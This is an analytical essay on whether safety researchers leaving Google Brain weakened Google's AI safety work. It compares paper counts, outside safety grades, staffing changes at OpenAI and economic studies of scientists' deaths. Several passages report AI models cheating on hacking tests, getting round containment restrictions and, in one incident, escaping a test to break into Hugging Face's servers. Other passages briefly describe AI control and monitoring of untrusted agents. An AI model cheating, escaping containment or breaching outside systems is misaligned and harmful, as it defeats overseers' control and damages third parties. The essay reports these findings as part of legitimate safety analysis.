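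Google's *Building for our AI future* lends these fears some support through the reason it gave for the 2024 reorganisation. If a responsibility team is more useful when it is close to developers, moving it away from them should make it less useful. But these fears were predictions, since staff voiced them before the move took effect.

### The view of someone who stayed

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team, said in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025 that safety work at Google is slow mainly because it is hard to put known ideas into practice.

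Google has to produce a single Gemini model that meets something like a hundred requirements, including following instructions, behaving safely, speaking many languages and running fast. A change meant to improve one of these can unexpectedly damage another, so every safety change takes a lot of checking and the company can make only a few at a time.

Shah advised outsiders to treat AI companies as "apathetic" rather than hostile. He thought Google DeepMind did care, noting that it had paid for an AGI safety team for years without having to. But he thought everyone there was busy, so a proposal had a better chance if it spelled out exactly what to do and why it wouldn't harm the other requirements. Turner's 25-page proposal was specific, and the senior policy staff still didn't answer it. However, Shah's advice was about technical changes to a model, which are a different kind of request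 from a contract that restricts a customer.

Google can react faster with filters outside the model, which developers can aim at particular prompts or problems without changing the model itself. These filters are also the safeguards most affected by the Pentagon agreement. Turner wrote at the time that Google had committed to modifying its safety filters at the government's request, and Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Nolan that the terms oblige Google to remove safeguards that block a lawful use. So the contract did affect the safety team's area of work, at least for the versions of Gemini that the military uses.

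Because of these difficulties, Shah's team had come to need more software engineers over the previous year or two, along with people content to do the obvious thing and get it into the product. It had less need for people who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. If the team hired accordingly, its paper count could fall while its effect on Gemini grew.

Shah's explanation also affects what a departure costs. A company can get ideas back from people who have left, or from people it never employed. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named the work on AI control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. AI control is the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it may be trying to cause harm. Redwood's researchers distinguished models that developers can trust from more capable ones that they can't, and worked out how to test arrangements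 for monitoring the untrusted ones. Shah expected Google to rely on arguments of this type, in the medium term, to show that Gemini is safe to use inside the company. (One of Redwood's leaders, Buck Shlegeris, had co-written a scalable oversight paper with Amodei in 2018.)

Only Google's own staff can fit such ideas into Gemini. If the same was true at Brain, the worst consequence of the early departures would have been the lack of a group that could work with Brain's developers, rather than the missing papers. But implementation was probably a smaller part of the problem in 2017. Shah was describing a huge commercial product in 2025, while Brain's models in 2017 were research projects with far fewer requirements to satisfy. Amodei also thought at the time that the field had more promising directions than people to explore them.

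Shah and Turner also disagree about safety commitments. Shah doubts the value of firm ones because researchers keep changing their minds about what works. Two or three years before the interview, many of them wanted to add alignment research to a model's training data so that the model could help with that research. By 2025 many preferred to filter it out, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI or to evade the safeguards it describes. A company that had promised to add the material would have been committed to a bad policy.

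Turner drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Pentagon contract, and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Their examples are so different that both could be right. Researchers may discover that a training method was a mistake, but a ban on supplying autonomous weapons is a moral choice, and new research is much less likely to make it obsolete. Shah also wanted outside accountability, through expert oversight. He gave the interview four months before Google signed with the Pentagon, so he was not defending that decision when he said the company cares.

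### Whose accounts reach the public

People who leave a company and write about it are unusual. Carlini acknowledged that being able to give up a good job over research rules was a privilege. He compared seven years at Google with more than twenty hours of conversations at Anthropic, which was trying to recruit him, and he said Anthropic had given him assurances that other people might not get. That comparison was bound to favour Anthropic, though he may still have been right about Google.

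Public letters also leave out unflattering motives. Current and former employees who spoke to Nolan anonymously mentioned burnout, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get shares in rival labs before those companies went public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. A Google spokesperson replied that people regularly move between technology companies. Few people write publicly about leaving for shares, so the published accounts probably overstate how often people leave on principle.

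Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 20 of them are unhappy with its leadership. Ten of the unhappy researchers leave, and four of those publish their reasons. Eight contented researchers leave for more money and publish nothing. All four public accounts are complaints, although 80% of the lab was content. If 40 researchers had been unhappy and behaved the same way, there would be eight accounts, all complaints. Outsiders don't know how often unhappy researchers go public, so they can't tell from the number of accounts how unhappy the lab was.

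The researchers who stay are also a selected group. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and he thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on whether AI systems are technically safe. Someone who thought disaster likely or such teams useless would have been less inclined to spend five years on one. Shah was also speaking as a manager with jobs to fill, though he acknowledged that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

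Unhappy employees who stay seldom speak under their own names, though Kirsch is an exception. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement because Google had never clearly told them. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over an earlier military contract, said in the same article that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. If so, Google's staff have fewer ways to find out whether colleagues share their complaints, and even an honest insider may misjudge how common a complaint is.

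### Has anyone inside blamed the early departures?

None of these people attributes a weakness in Google's safety research to the departures of 2016 to 2018. Carlini blamed the leadership of the merged lab, Gebru blamed an approval process and the way Google treated her, and Turner blamed a contract. Shah described how hard it is to change a complicated product.

Some employees in Dean's unit came closest to saying that departures had weakened Google's safety research in December 2020, after Gebru left. According to BloombergQuint, they pointed to earlier departures as a sign of low morale, and Mitchell wrote of the "chilling effects" of decisions made behind the scenes. But they were referring to people who had criticised Google's approach to AI ethics and left within the previous two years, and by then Amodei had been gone for more than four years.

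Carlini's account counts against the idea that the early exits weakened Brain's security research. He arrived two years after Amodei left and the same year Olah left, and he remembered Brain at that time as the best place in the world for his kind of work. He would have been well placed to notice if those exits had damaged research on adversarial examples or privacy.

His silence about long-term safety is much less informative, because he worked on something else. Shah and Turner came to DeepMind after Olah had left Brain, so they had no earlier period to compare. People also find it easier to notice a rule that blocks their paper than the absence of a team. The most direct insider evidence on long-term safety at Brain is Amodei's remark to Wiblin in 2017, in which he named only Olah.

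## How Google's safety work compares with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

If the early departures still hurt Google, its safety work should look worse today than the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, where several of those researchers went. Outsiders have compared the three companies' papers and policies and tested some of their models.

All such comparisons tend to exaggerate what Google lost. Suppose two labs have ten safety researchers each, and one moves from the first to the second. They now have nine and eleven, a gap of two, although the first lab lost only one. If the second lab then hires ten people from universities, the gap grows to twelve, though the first lab's loss is still one. Similarly, Google could trail Anthropic by a long way mainly because Anthropic grew.

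### Counting papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an early count from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers 80 papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, a category that includes debate. Another 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, ten on robustness and nine on testing models for dangerous properties. None was on AI control, the subject of the outside research that Shah later said had helped Google DeepMind most.

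Feedback research may have come first partly for commercial reasons, since it also makes chatbots more helpful. Anthropic was far ahead in interpretability, which has a less direct payoff. It produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues initially found, before a correction raised the total to 19. Olah took that line of research from Google to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, so Anthropic's share fits the early departures better than any other figure in these comparisons.

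*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* may overstate Anthropic's lead, though. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader reported that its data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. To be included, a paper needed certain keywords in its title or a link on the company's website. Anthropic's informal research updates counted because Anthropic labeled them as papers on its website. Even if Google wrote all five of the papers that weren't Anthropic's, doubling its total to account for the missing work would give ten, still fewer than Anthropic's twelve.

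The count is also of little use for judging Google Brain, because it left Brain out until the merger in April 2023. For the first 15 of its 31 months, it compared OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind alone.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted all of Google together and used a much broader definition of safety, which included privacy, security and bias. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It split the credit for papers written across several institutions, so a company with two of four authors got credit for half a paper.

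On this measure, Google DeepMind was the only company whose output stood out, with more safety papers than any of the universities. Anthropic and OpenAI did better on citations. Google's total included a noticeable amount of work on privacy and security, where Brain was already strong before Amodei left. Strauss and colleagues also found that interest in bias had declined at the companies in general, which makes it harder to blame a decline at Google on Gebru's exit.

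The citation totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. The data left out about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's best-known paper on training language models to follow instructions. All the OpenAI papers in the sample, on safety or anything else, had 17,709 citations in total.

The newest count is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, extended a list compiled by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman from July 2025 to the end of May 2026. The list covers research that could plausibly help prevent extreme harm, such as interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous abilities. It leaves out the safety reports that accompany new models and research on chatbots' factual errors.

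| Year | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| January to May 2026 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 46 |

The dates fit poorly with the idea that the departures of 2016 to 2018 made Google fall behind. Google published the most in 2023, and Anthropic did not clearly overtake it until 2025. Most of that change came from Anthropic, whose count rose by nine while Google's fell by two.

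The small fall at Google has more recent explanations. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published work on generative AI of all kinds dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, and thought the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Carlini's complaint about getting papers approved is consistent with this. Shah's team had also come to need engineers more than people who wanted to write papers. The fall may not last. If Google kept up its pace from the first five months of 2026, it would finish the year with about 17 papers, its highest total in the table.

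These figures reflect the work of London-based DeepMind more than that of Brain. DeepMind's researchers could have kept Google's total high even if Brain never recovered from losing Amodei and Olah.

### Adjusting for size

Google is a much larger research organisation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues credited it with 969 papers on generative AI, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Dividing the Future of Life Institute's counts of safety papers by those totals gives about 4 safety papers per 100 generative AI papers at Google, 44 at OpenAI and 74 at Anthropic. These ratios are very rough because the two sources cover different years and treat shared papers differently, but those differences alone can't explain a tenfold gap.

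The totals are a worse problem. AI companies publish little of their work on making their main language models more capable, because competitors could use it. They are freer to publish other science, and Google does far more of that than OpenAI or Anthropic. A lab that publishes its safety research but keeps its product research secret will appear to work almost entirely on safety.

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 233 DeepMind papers, 59 OpenAI blog posts and 86 Anthropic posts. Applications and experimental work made up much of DeepMind's list, and safety's share of Anthropic's posts had fallen over time. Readers objected that Google's science papers distorted its safety share, and that many of Anthropic's safety posts appeared only on a separate website that Finke had not searched. One argued that the important measure is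 how much of each company's work on its leading language models goes into safety, and that published papers cannot show this.

A better comparison would account for headcount. DeepMind's long-term safety team had 30 to 50 people in August 2024, and the institute's list has 11 Google DeepMind papers for that year, or roughly one for every three to five people. Without equally careful headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic, it is impossible to tell whether that rate is high or low.

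### Grades from an outside panel

The index grades nine companies. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the results. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic got 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28 (a C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (a C). The order was the same in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where the scores were 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08.

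| Area | Main subjects | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | Written rules for handling severe risks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | Long-term plans, internal monitoring, safety research | D | D+ | D+ |
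| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | C- | C | B |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, incidents and lobbying | B- | B- | B+ |

Very little of a company's overall score reflects technical safety research, which is one of four indicators under existential safety, itself one of six areas. If the experts gave those four indicators equal weight, research would account for about 4% of the score (1/4 × 1/6).

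If we convert the letter grades back into points, Anthropic's total across the six areas is 3.6 points higher than Google's. Governance accounts for 1.3 of those points, and existential safety for only 0.3. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal duty to serve a stated public purpose, and an independent trust chooses some of its directors. Google belongs to an ordinary listed company. Amodei and his co-founders could choose Anthropic's structure because they were starting a new company, and they could hardly have given Google the same structure by staying at Brain.

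OpenAI's score is another reason not to blame Google's lower score on its earlier departures. OpenAI has lost more safety researchers than Google, including Amodei, Olah and Leike, yet the panel graded it slightly higher overall. The losses may still have hurt OpenAI's safety work, since it may have replaced the people who left, or might have scored even higher if they had stayed.

The index also criticises Google's promises. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google wrote that it "would put on hold" a model it could not make safe enough. In the second version, Google said only that its response might include a pause, and in the third it made no commitment to one. The institute recommended that Google reverse this change and make clear who inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

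Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index's finding that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop training larger models if its safety measures fell behind. In 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one that depends partly on what its competitors do. Amodei was running Anthropic at the time, so keeping him as a researcher probably would not have held Google to a stricter promise.

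The grades rest mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so a company can lose marks for good work it doesn't publish. Under internal monitoring, for example, the index describes a system at OpenAI that checks the full records of its coding agents, including their written reasoning. Google's entry mentions only what the company will do, under the framework, if it judges the risk unacceptable. In July, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, Google's safety team described monitors it had helped build for the company's own agents. The experts might have graded Google higher if they had known about these monitors.

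Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another records whether it completed the institute's survey. All three companies completed the survey, and none seems to have publicly disputed the institute's July grades.

### How often released models cheat

Anyone with access to a finished model can test it, so these tests don't depend on what companies disclose. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in exercises where a model had to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. It counted any shortcut that the rules banned or that went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The test didn't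 include Google's models, so it can't show how they compare.

Some of those differences may be due to chance. The institute ran each model 475 times. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about four percentage points, more than the 3.5 points separating Opus 4.7 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two models could also have the same cheating rate even if one of them did far more dangerous things. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while Anthropic's got round the restrictions meant to contain them.

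The UK institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its model, including the training meant to make it behave well, and not just on the model's capability. Safety researchers can therefore reduce cheating, but only if the company uses their methods in the model it releases. Those methods can come from people who have left, as was partly the case with the human-preferences method. A cheating rate from 2026 mostly reflects recent decisions about what to train for, how much to test and when to release, so a high rate for a Google model would be weak evidence about the effect of departures eight to ten years earlier.

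## What happened after comparable departures elsewhere

OpenAI lost many safety researchers around the end of 2020 and again in 2024. It is the closest comparison for Google Brain, because it is also an AI lab and many of the people who left kept working on safety elsewhere. Economists have used better methods to study what happens to scientists when an eminent colleague dies or is dismissed by a government, but that comparison is more distant.

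### OpenAI after Anthropic's founders left

Hilton (2022), then an OpenAI employee, argued in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that most of the company's alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as their designers intend, had not gone to Anthropic. The main alignment group, apart from interpretability, was the Reflection team, which Irving had once led. It had seven members when Anthropic's founders left at the end of 2020. By August 2022, four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic.

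Other readers accepted those figures but thought they gave the wrong impression. One reply to Hilton listed the people who had gone:

- Paul Christiano, who led the alignment team and left to work independently;
- Chris Olah, who led interpretability;
- Daniela Amodei, the vice president who oversaw the safety and policy teams;
- Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, who had built several of the long-term safety teams before his promotion.

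Everyone on that list except Christiano went to Anthropic. So did Jack Clark, who directed policy, and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3. The list's compiler relied partly on LinkedIn profiles and had not tried to record new hires in the same way.

Another commenter thought many of those who left cared about safety but had other jobs, often in engineering, and had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and other priorities. A former employee wrote in the same discussion that safety-minded staff had objected to decisions that sped up AI development, and that this was ultimately related to many of the departures. A count of the safety team misses people who cared about safety but had other jobs. Lists of people who left Google may miss them too, since they include only researchers who became known for safety work.

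OpenAI's alignment research nevertheless grew after the split. Jan Leike came from DeepMind to lead the team, so OpenAI filled its vacancy partly by hiring from Google. Hilton listed four projects from the period. In one, a model summarised books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, which applied Christiano and Amodei's idea of splitting a hard task into easier ones. In another, models criticised their own answers to help people find mistakes. InstructGPT used human ratings to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and WebGPT trained it to answer questions using a search engine.

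Hilton estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI were doing alignment research in August 2022, and about 100 were working on making its models more capable. One commenter objected that InstructGPT and WebGPT mainly made OpenAI's models more useful to customers, and guessed that the true number of full-time alignment researchers was around ten, perhaps slightly fewer. Ten would still have been more than the seven on the team before the split.

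Hilton was defending his employer, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reviewed a draft of the post. In March 2026 Hilton added a warning that OpenAI and its leaders have "a strong tendency to make misleading statements", and that many of the post's claims no longer held. The figures for the seven-person team are still fairly reliable, because readers eager to criticise the post checked them and agreed.

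Interpretability did much worse. Hilton acknowledged that most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped after the split. Several members of Olah's team stayed at the company, but most no longer worked on interpretability. Something similar had happened at Google two years earlier, when Mordvintsev stayed but switched to cellular automata.

Olah has left two companies, and each time the research stopped or nearly stopped within about two years, although some of the people who knew how to do it stayed. This makes it more likely that Olah's exit caused the gap at Google. But these are only two cases, and Olah took colleagues along both times, so the effect of losing a leader can't be separated from the effect of losing half a team. The alignment team also lost its leader, but it kept most of its members and soon had a new leader with a reputation in the field.

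### The departures of 2024

In May 2024, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned from OpenAI. They had jointly led the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

More people left OpenAI over the summer. In Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company from 2022 until April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. The article named ten who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also co-wrote "Concrete Problems". Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up", he said.

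Counts of OpenAI's safety staff since 2017 show how quickly the group grew and then shrank, though each count used its own definition.

| When | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 2 | The safety team |
| November 2018 | About 6 | The safety team |
| End of 2020 | 7 | The Reflection team, without interpretability |
| August 2022 | About 30 | Alignment researchers, as Hilton counted them |
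| Before the 2024 departures | About 30 | Staff working on AGI safety, by Kokotajlo's estimate |
| August 2024 | About 16 | Those of Kokotajlo's 30 who remained |

Kokotajlo's estimate doesn't show that the group stopped growing between 2022 and 2024. He may have counted governance researchers and left out some of the people who worked on InstructGPT and similar projects. His estimate is also of how many of the original 30 remained, so it excludes anyone OpenAI hired to replace them.

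OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had set up a committee in May to advise on safety and security decisions, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. These steps may help with oversight, but they do not replace researchers. Kokotajlo said that some of the superalignment team's remaining members had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, so closing the team did not end all its research.

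OpenAI's published safety research did not collapse either. Its yearly total in the Future of Life Institute's list rose sharply in 2024, the year of the departures. Some of the 2024 papers were probably the work of people who had already left, since research takes months to write up. That explanation is weaker for 2025, when the total was still well above that of 2023. Oddly, the year with the fewest papers came before the departures, when the safety staff should have been at full strength. A company's paper count can evidently move in the opposite direction from its staff, at least for a year or two, which is another reason not to read much into the small number of long-term safety papers from Google Brain.

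Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was suitable to publish. Carlini made a similar complaint about Google DeepMind seven months later. Google had not recently lost half its safety team, so these restrictions probably stem more from competition between AI companies than from departures.

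How much OpenAI lost depends on whether long-term safety research is useful. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both consider the worries about AGI overblown, according to Goldman. But Goldman also points out that researchers concerned with AGI developed some of the best methods for controlling current models. One example is the human-preferences work that Amodei and Christiano did with DeepMind. Even if AGI never arrives, a company that sells chatbots would be worse off without people who can do such work.

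### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's most recent loss of safety researchers was smaller, and it was the company's decision. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation. The three published a letter a week later. OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

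OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no further details. Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

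Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three employees for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also worried OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment. The company says it has not abandoned the commitment.

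The public evidence does not settle who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a rule about sensitive information while sincerely trying to help an outside investigator, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly because the investigation embarrassed it.

Whatever the reason, dismissals can do harm that ordinary resignations do not. The three wrote that OpenAI's statements about their removal, inside and outside the company, had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. If so, this mainly harms the researchers who remain. Nothing similar seems to have happened when Amodei and Olah left Google Brain. They went to jobs they wanted, and their colleagues had no reason to conclude that safety research would hurt their careers there.

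### Coauthors of scientists who died suddenly

At OpenAI, as at Google, people left partly because the company was changing, and those changes would have affected its research even if no one had left. Neither company's history can therefore show how much the departures themselves affected research. To isolate the effect of losing a colleague, economists have looked for losses unrelated to the state of the workplace, and sudden death is one of the few.

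In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They drew them from a list of 10,349 scientists with exceptional funding, citations, patents or prizes. On average, the 112 scientists died at 57 and had published about 140 papers. Together they had 5,267 coauthors on the staff of American medical schools.

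The researchers then paired 5,064 of those coauthors with scientists whose star collaborators had not died, for comparison. The two groups were at similar career stages, had published at similar rates up to the death, and had worked with their stars about as often and as recently. If the coauthors of the dead stars fell behind afterwards, the death was the likely reason.

They measured a coauthor's output as the number of papers in a year, counting a paper for more if it appeared in a widely cited journal. In simplified form, their model of expected output was

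E[y] = exp(βD + a + t + c)

where y is a coauthor's output in a given year, D is 0 until the star's death and 1 from the following year, a allows for the coauthor's career stage, t for the calendar year, and c for everything about the pair that stays the same. The estimate of β was −0.086, which means that output fell by 1 − e^(−0.086), or about 8.2%. When they left out papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%.

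The decline took three or four years to become clear, and the coauthors never caught up. Grief would more likely have caused a sharp drop followed by a recovery. Azoulay and colleagues think the delay reflects the time coauthors take to use up the star's last ideas and reach their next grant application.

Their explanation is that coauthors lost a source of ideas. They reached this conclusion partly by testing alternatives. If stars mainly helped people get money, the coauthors of stars with connections to government grant panels should have suffered more, but they did not. Former students of the star did no worse than anyone else. Coauthors suffered more if the star's work was heavily cited, though that difference was only weakly significant. They suffered hardly more if the star was especially well funded.

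The coauthors whose subjects were closest to the star's lost the most. The estimates in the working-paper version imply a fall of about 17% for the closest quarter of coauthors, against 6.5% for the rest. (The text of that version gives 12.2% for the closest group, which does not match the estimates.) Coauthors at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues warn that this result could hide several effects, because a university may also compensate people for losing a colleague, for example with money or laboratory space.

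### Newcomers in a dead scientist's field

A star scientist's death can also help researchers outside the star's circle. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the narrow fields in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died prematurely with similar fields whose stars lived. The stars' collaborators published far fewer papers, as the earlier study would predict. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more on average, according to the working-paper version.

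The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited, so they were not simply finishing the dead scientist's projects. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* attributes this pattern to outsiders' reluctance to challenge the leader of a field while that person is alive. A field can therefore lose its most productive group and still do well, because others arrive with ideas the group would not have pursued.

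### German universities after 1933

Fabian Waldinger's studies of dismissals in Nazi Germany come closer to what happened at Google Brain, since most of the dismissed scientists survived and moved elsewhere. In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and politically unwelcome people from public posts. German universities dismissed between 13% and 18% of their researchers within about a year, according to Onozuka (小野塚, 2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012). The dismissed researchers had stronger records than average, and several had won Nobel Prizes.

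Some departments lost more than half their staff and others, sometimes in the same university, lost nobody, so Waldinger could compare the scientists who stayed in departments with heavy losses with those in departments with none. He found no evidence that losing departmental colleagues, even excellent ones, made the remaining scientists less productive. Azoulay and colleagues cited an earlier version of this work as consistent with their own finding that sharing an institution with the star made little difference.

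The departments did not recover from the dismissals. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) measured the output of whole departments and compared the effect of the dismissals with that of Allied bombing. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely output varied), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss was temporary.

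These results are compatible because a department's output depends on who works there as well as on how much each person publishes. The scientists who stayed kept working at about their usual rate, but the departments did not find equally good replacements for those who left. Losing stars did far more damage than losing other scientists, which Waldinger attributes to their importance in attracting other successful researchers.

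### What the studies predict for Google Brain

If Brain resembled these universities, most of its researchers should not have noticed that Amodei and Olah had gone, and most did not. Brain's robustness and privacy research continued, and so did Kim's interpretability group, even though it worked on a subject close to Olah's.

For close coauthors who stayed, *Superstar Extinction* predicts a modest, delayed fall in output, perhaps between 8% and 17%. Nobody could detect a fall that small at Brain. In the year a star died, the average coauthor's output was about 19 on the study's scale, so a fall of 8.2% is about 1.6, while the standard deviation between coauthors was about 32. The researchers could find such a small effect only because they compared thousands of people, whereas Amodei and Olah left a handful of close coauthors at Google. Mordvintsev is the best known of those who stayed, but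 one person's change of subject is weak evidence about the average.

The prediction about hiring fits Brain best. Had Amodei and Olah stayed, other people who cared about long-term safety would have had a reason to apply. Instead, OpenAI's safety team grew, and nobody built a similar one at Brain. On this account, Brain lost more by missing out on the colleagues the departing researchers would have attracted than by losing their own papers, so a count of departures would greatly understate the loss. Goodfellow's return to Google supports the same idea, since collaborators drew him back.

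Unlike in the dead scientists' fields, newcomers did not fill the gap at Google. No one at Brain took up scalable oversight, and sustained reverse-engineering restarted only in 2023. The reason may be that Olah had not been holding anyone back. At Google he was an enthusiast for an unusual subject, not the leader of an established field whom others were afraid to contradict, so when he left, the work lost a supporter.

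OpenAI's experience shows what can happen when a team with a shared programme loses its leader, which the studies of universities cannot. Its alignment research continued after its leader left in 2021, when the company had an existing team and a good successor to lead it. DeepMind also had both when Leike and Irving left, but Brain had neither in 2016.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The studies of scientists' deaths overstate Google's likely loss in one respect, because researchers who change employers can keep sharing ideas with former colleagues. Amodei and Olah both published with researchers at Google's labs after they left, and people who stayed could read everything else they wrote. Most of the coauthors in *Superstar Extinction* had not written a paper with the star for years, yet they still lost something when the star's ideas stopped. Google's researchers should have lost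 less, since they still had access to Amodei's and Olah's new work.

The German case shows, though, that scientists who survive a departure may still stop working with their former colleagues. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and many continued their careers, but Onozuka notes that their joint work with colleagues who stayed in Germany almost ended. Politics caused that break, and moving between Californian companies is a much smaller obstacle. Commercial rivalry may have had a similar but weaker effect, since Google and OpenAI published no large joint work in Olah's line of research after the activation atlas.

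On the other hand, Google's loss could be larger than the fall in output that these studies measure, even if the field as a whole lost nothing. Unlike a scientist who has died, one who moves to a new lab can recruit former colleagues. Schubert and Carter both followed Olah to OpenAI. A founder can recruit on a much larger scale, as Amodei did when a large group of OpenAI's staff left for Anthropic. Coauthors who leave with the star may well become more productive, but their old company gets none of the benefit.

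All of these studies also concern universities or medical schools, where scientists mostly choose their own subjects and publish what they find. Azoulay and colleagues left the question of how stars benefit companies for later research. An AI company can reassign people, close a team, or decide not to publish, and any of these could matter more than an 8% fall in a coauthor's output. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team within days of losing its leaders, while a university would find it much harder to abolish a subject after two professors resigned.

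The most serious difference is that Amodei and Olah chose to leave. The deaths and dismissals were worth studying because they had nothing to do with how well a department supported its research, so a later decline must have come from the loss itself. But whatever made OpenAI more attractive to Amodei might have kept other long-term safety researchers away from Brain even if he had stayed.

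## Whether gathering safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic helped the field

When a safety researcher leaves Google for OpenAI, the field has as many safety researchers as before. The move may help the field if the researcher does better work among people with the same concerns, but it may do harm if Google keeps building powerful models with too few people who know how to make them safe. The effect depends largely on how many safety researchers the other labs already have, and the available counts disagree.

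### How concentrated the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. The author's estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research.

A newer, rough estimate by Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, covers only companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the figures as about 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

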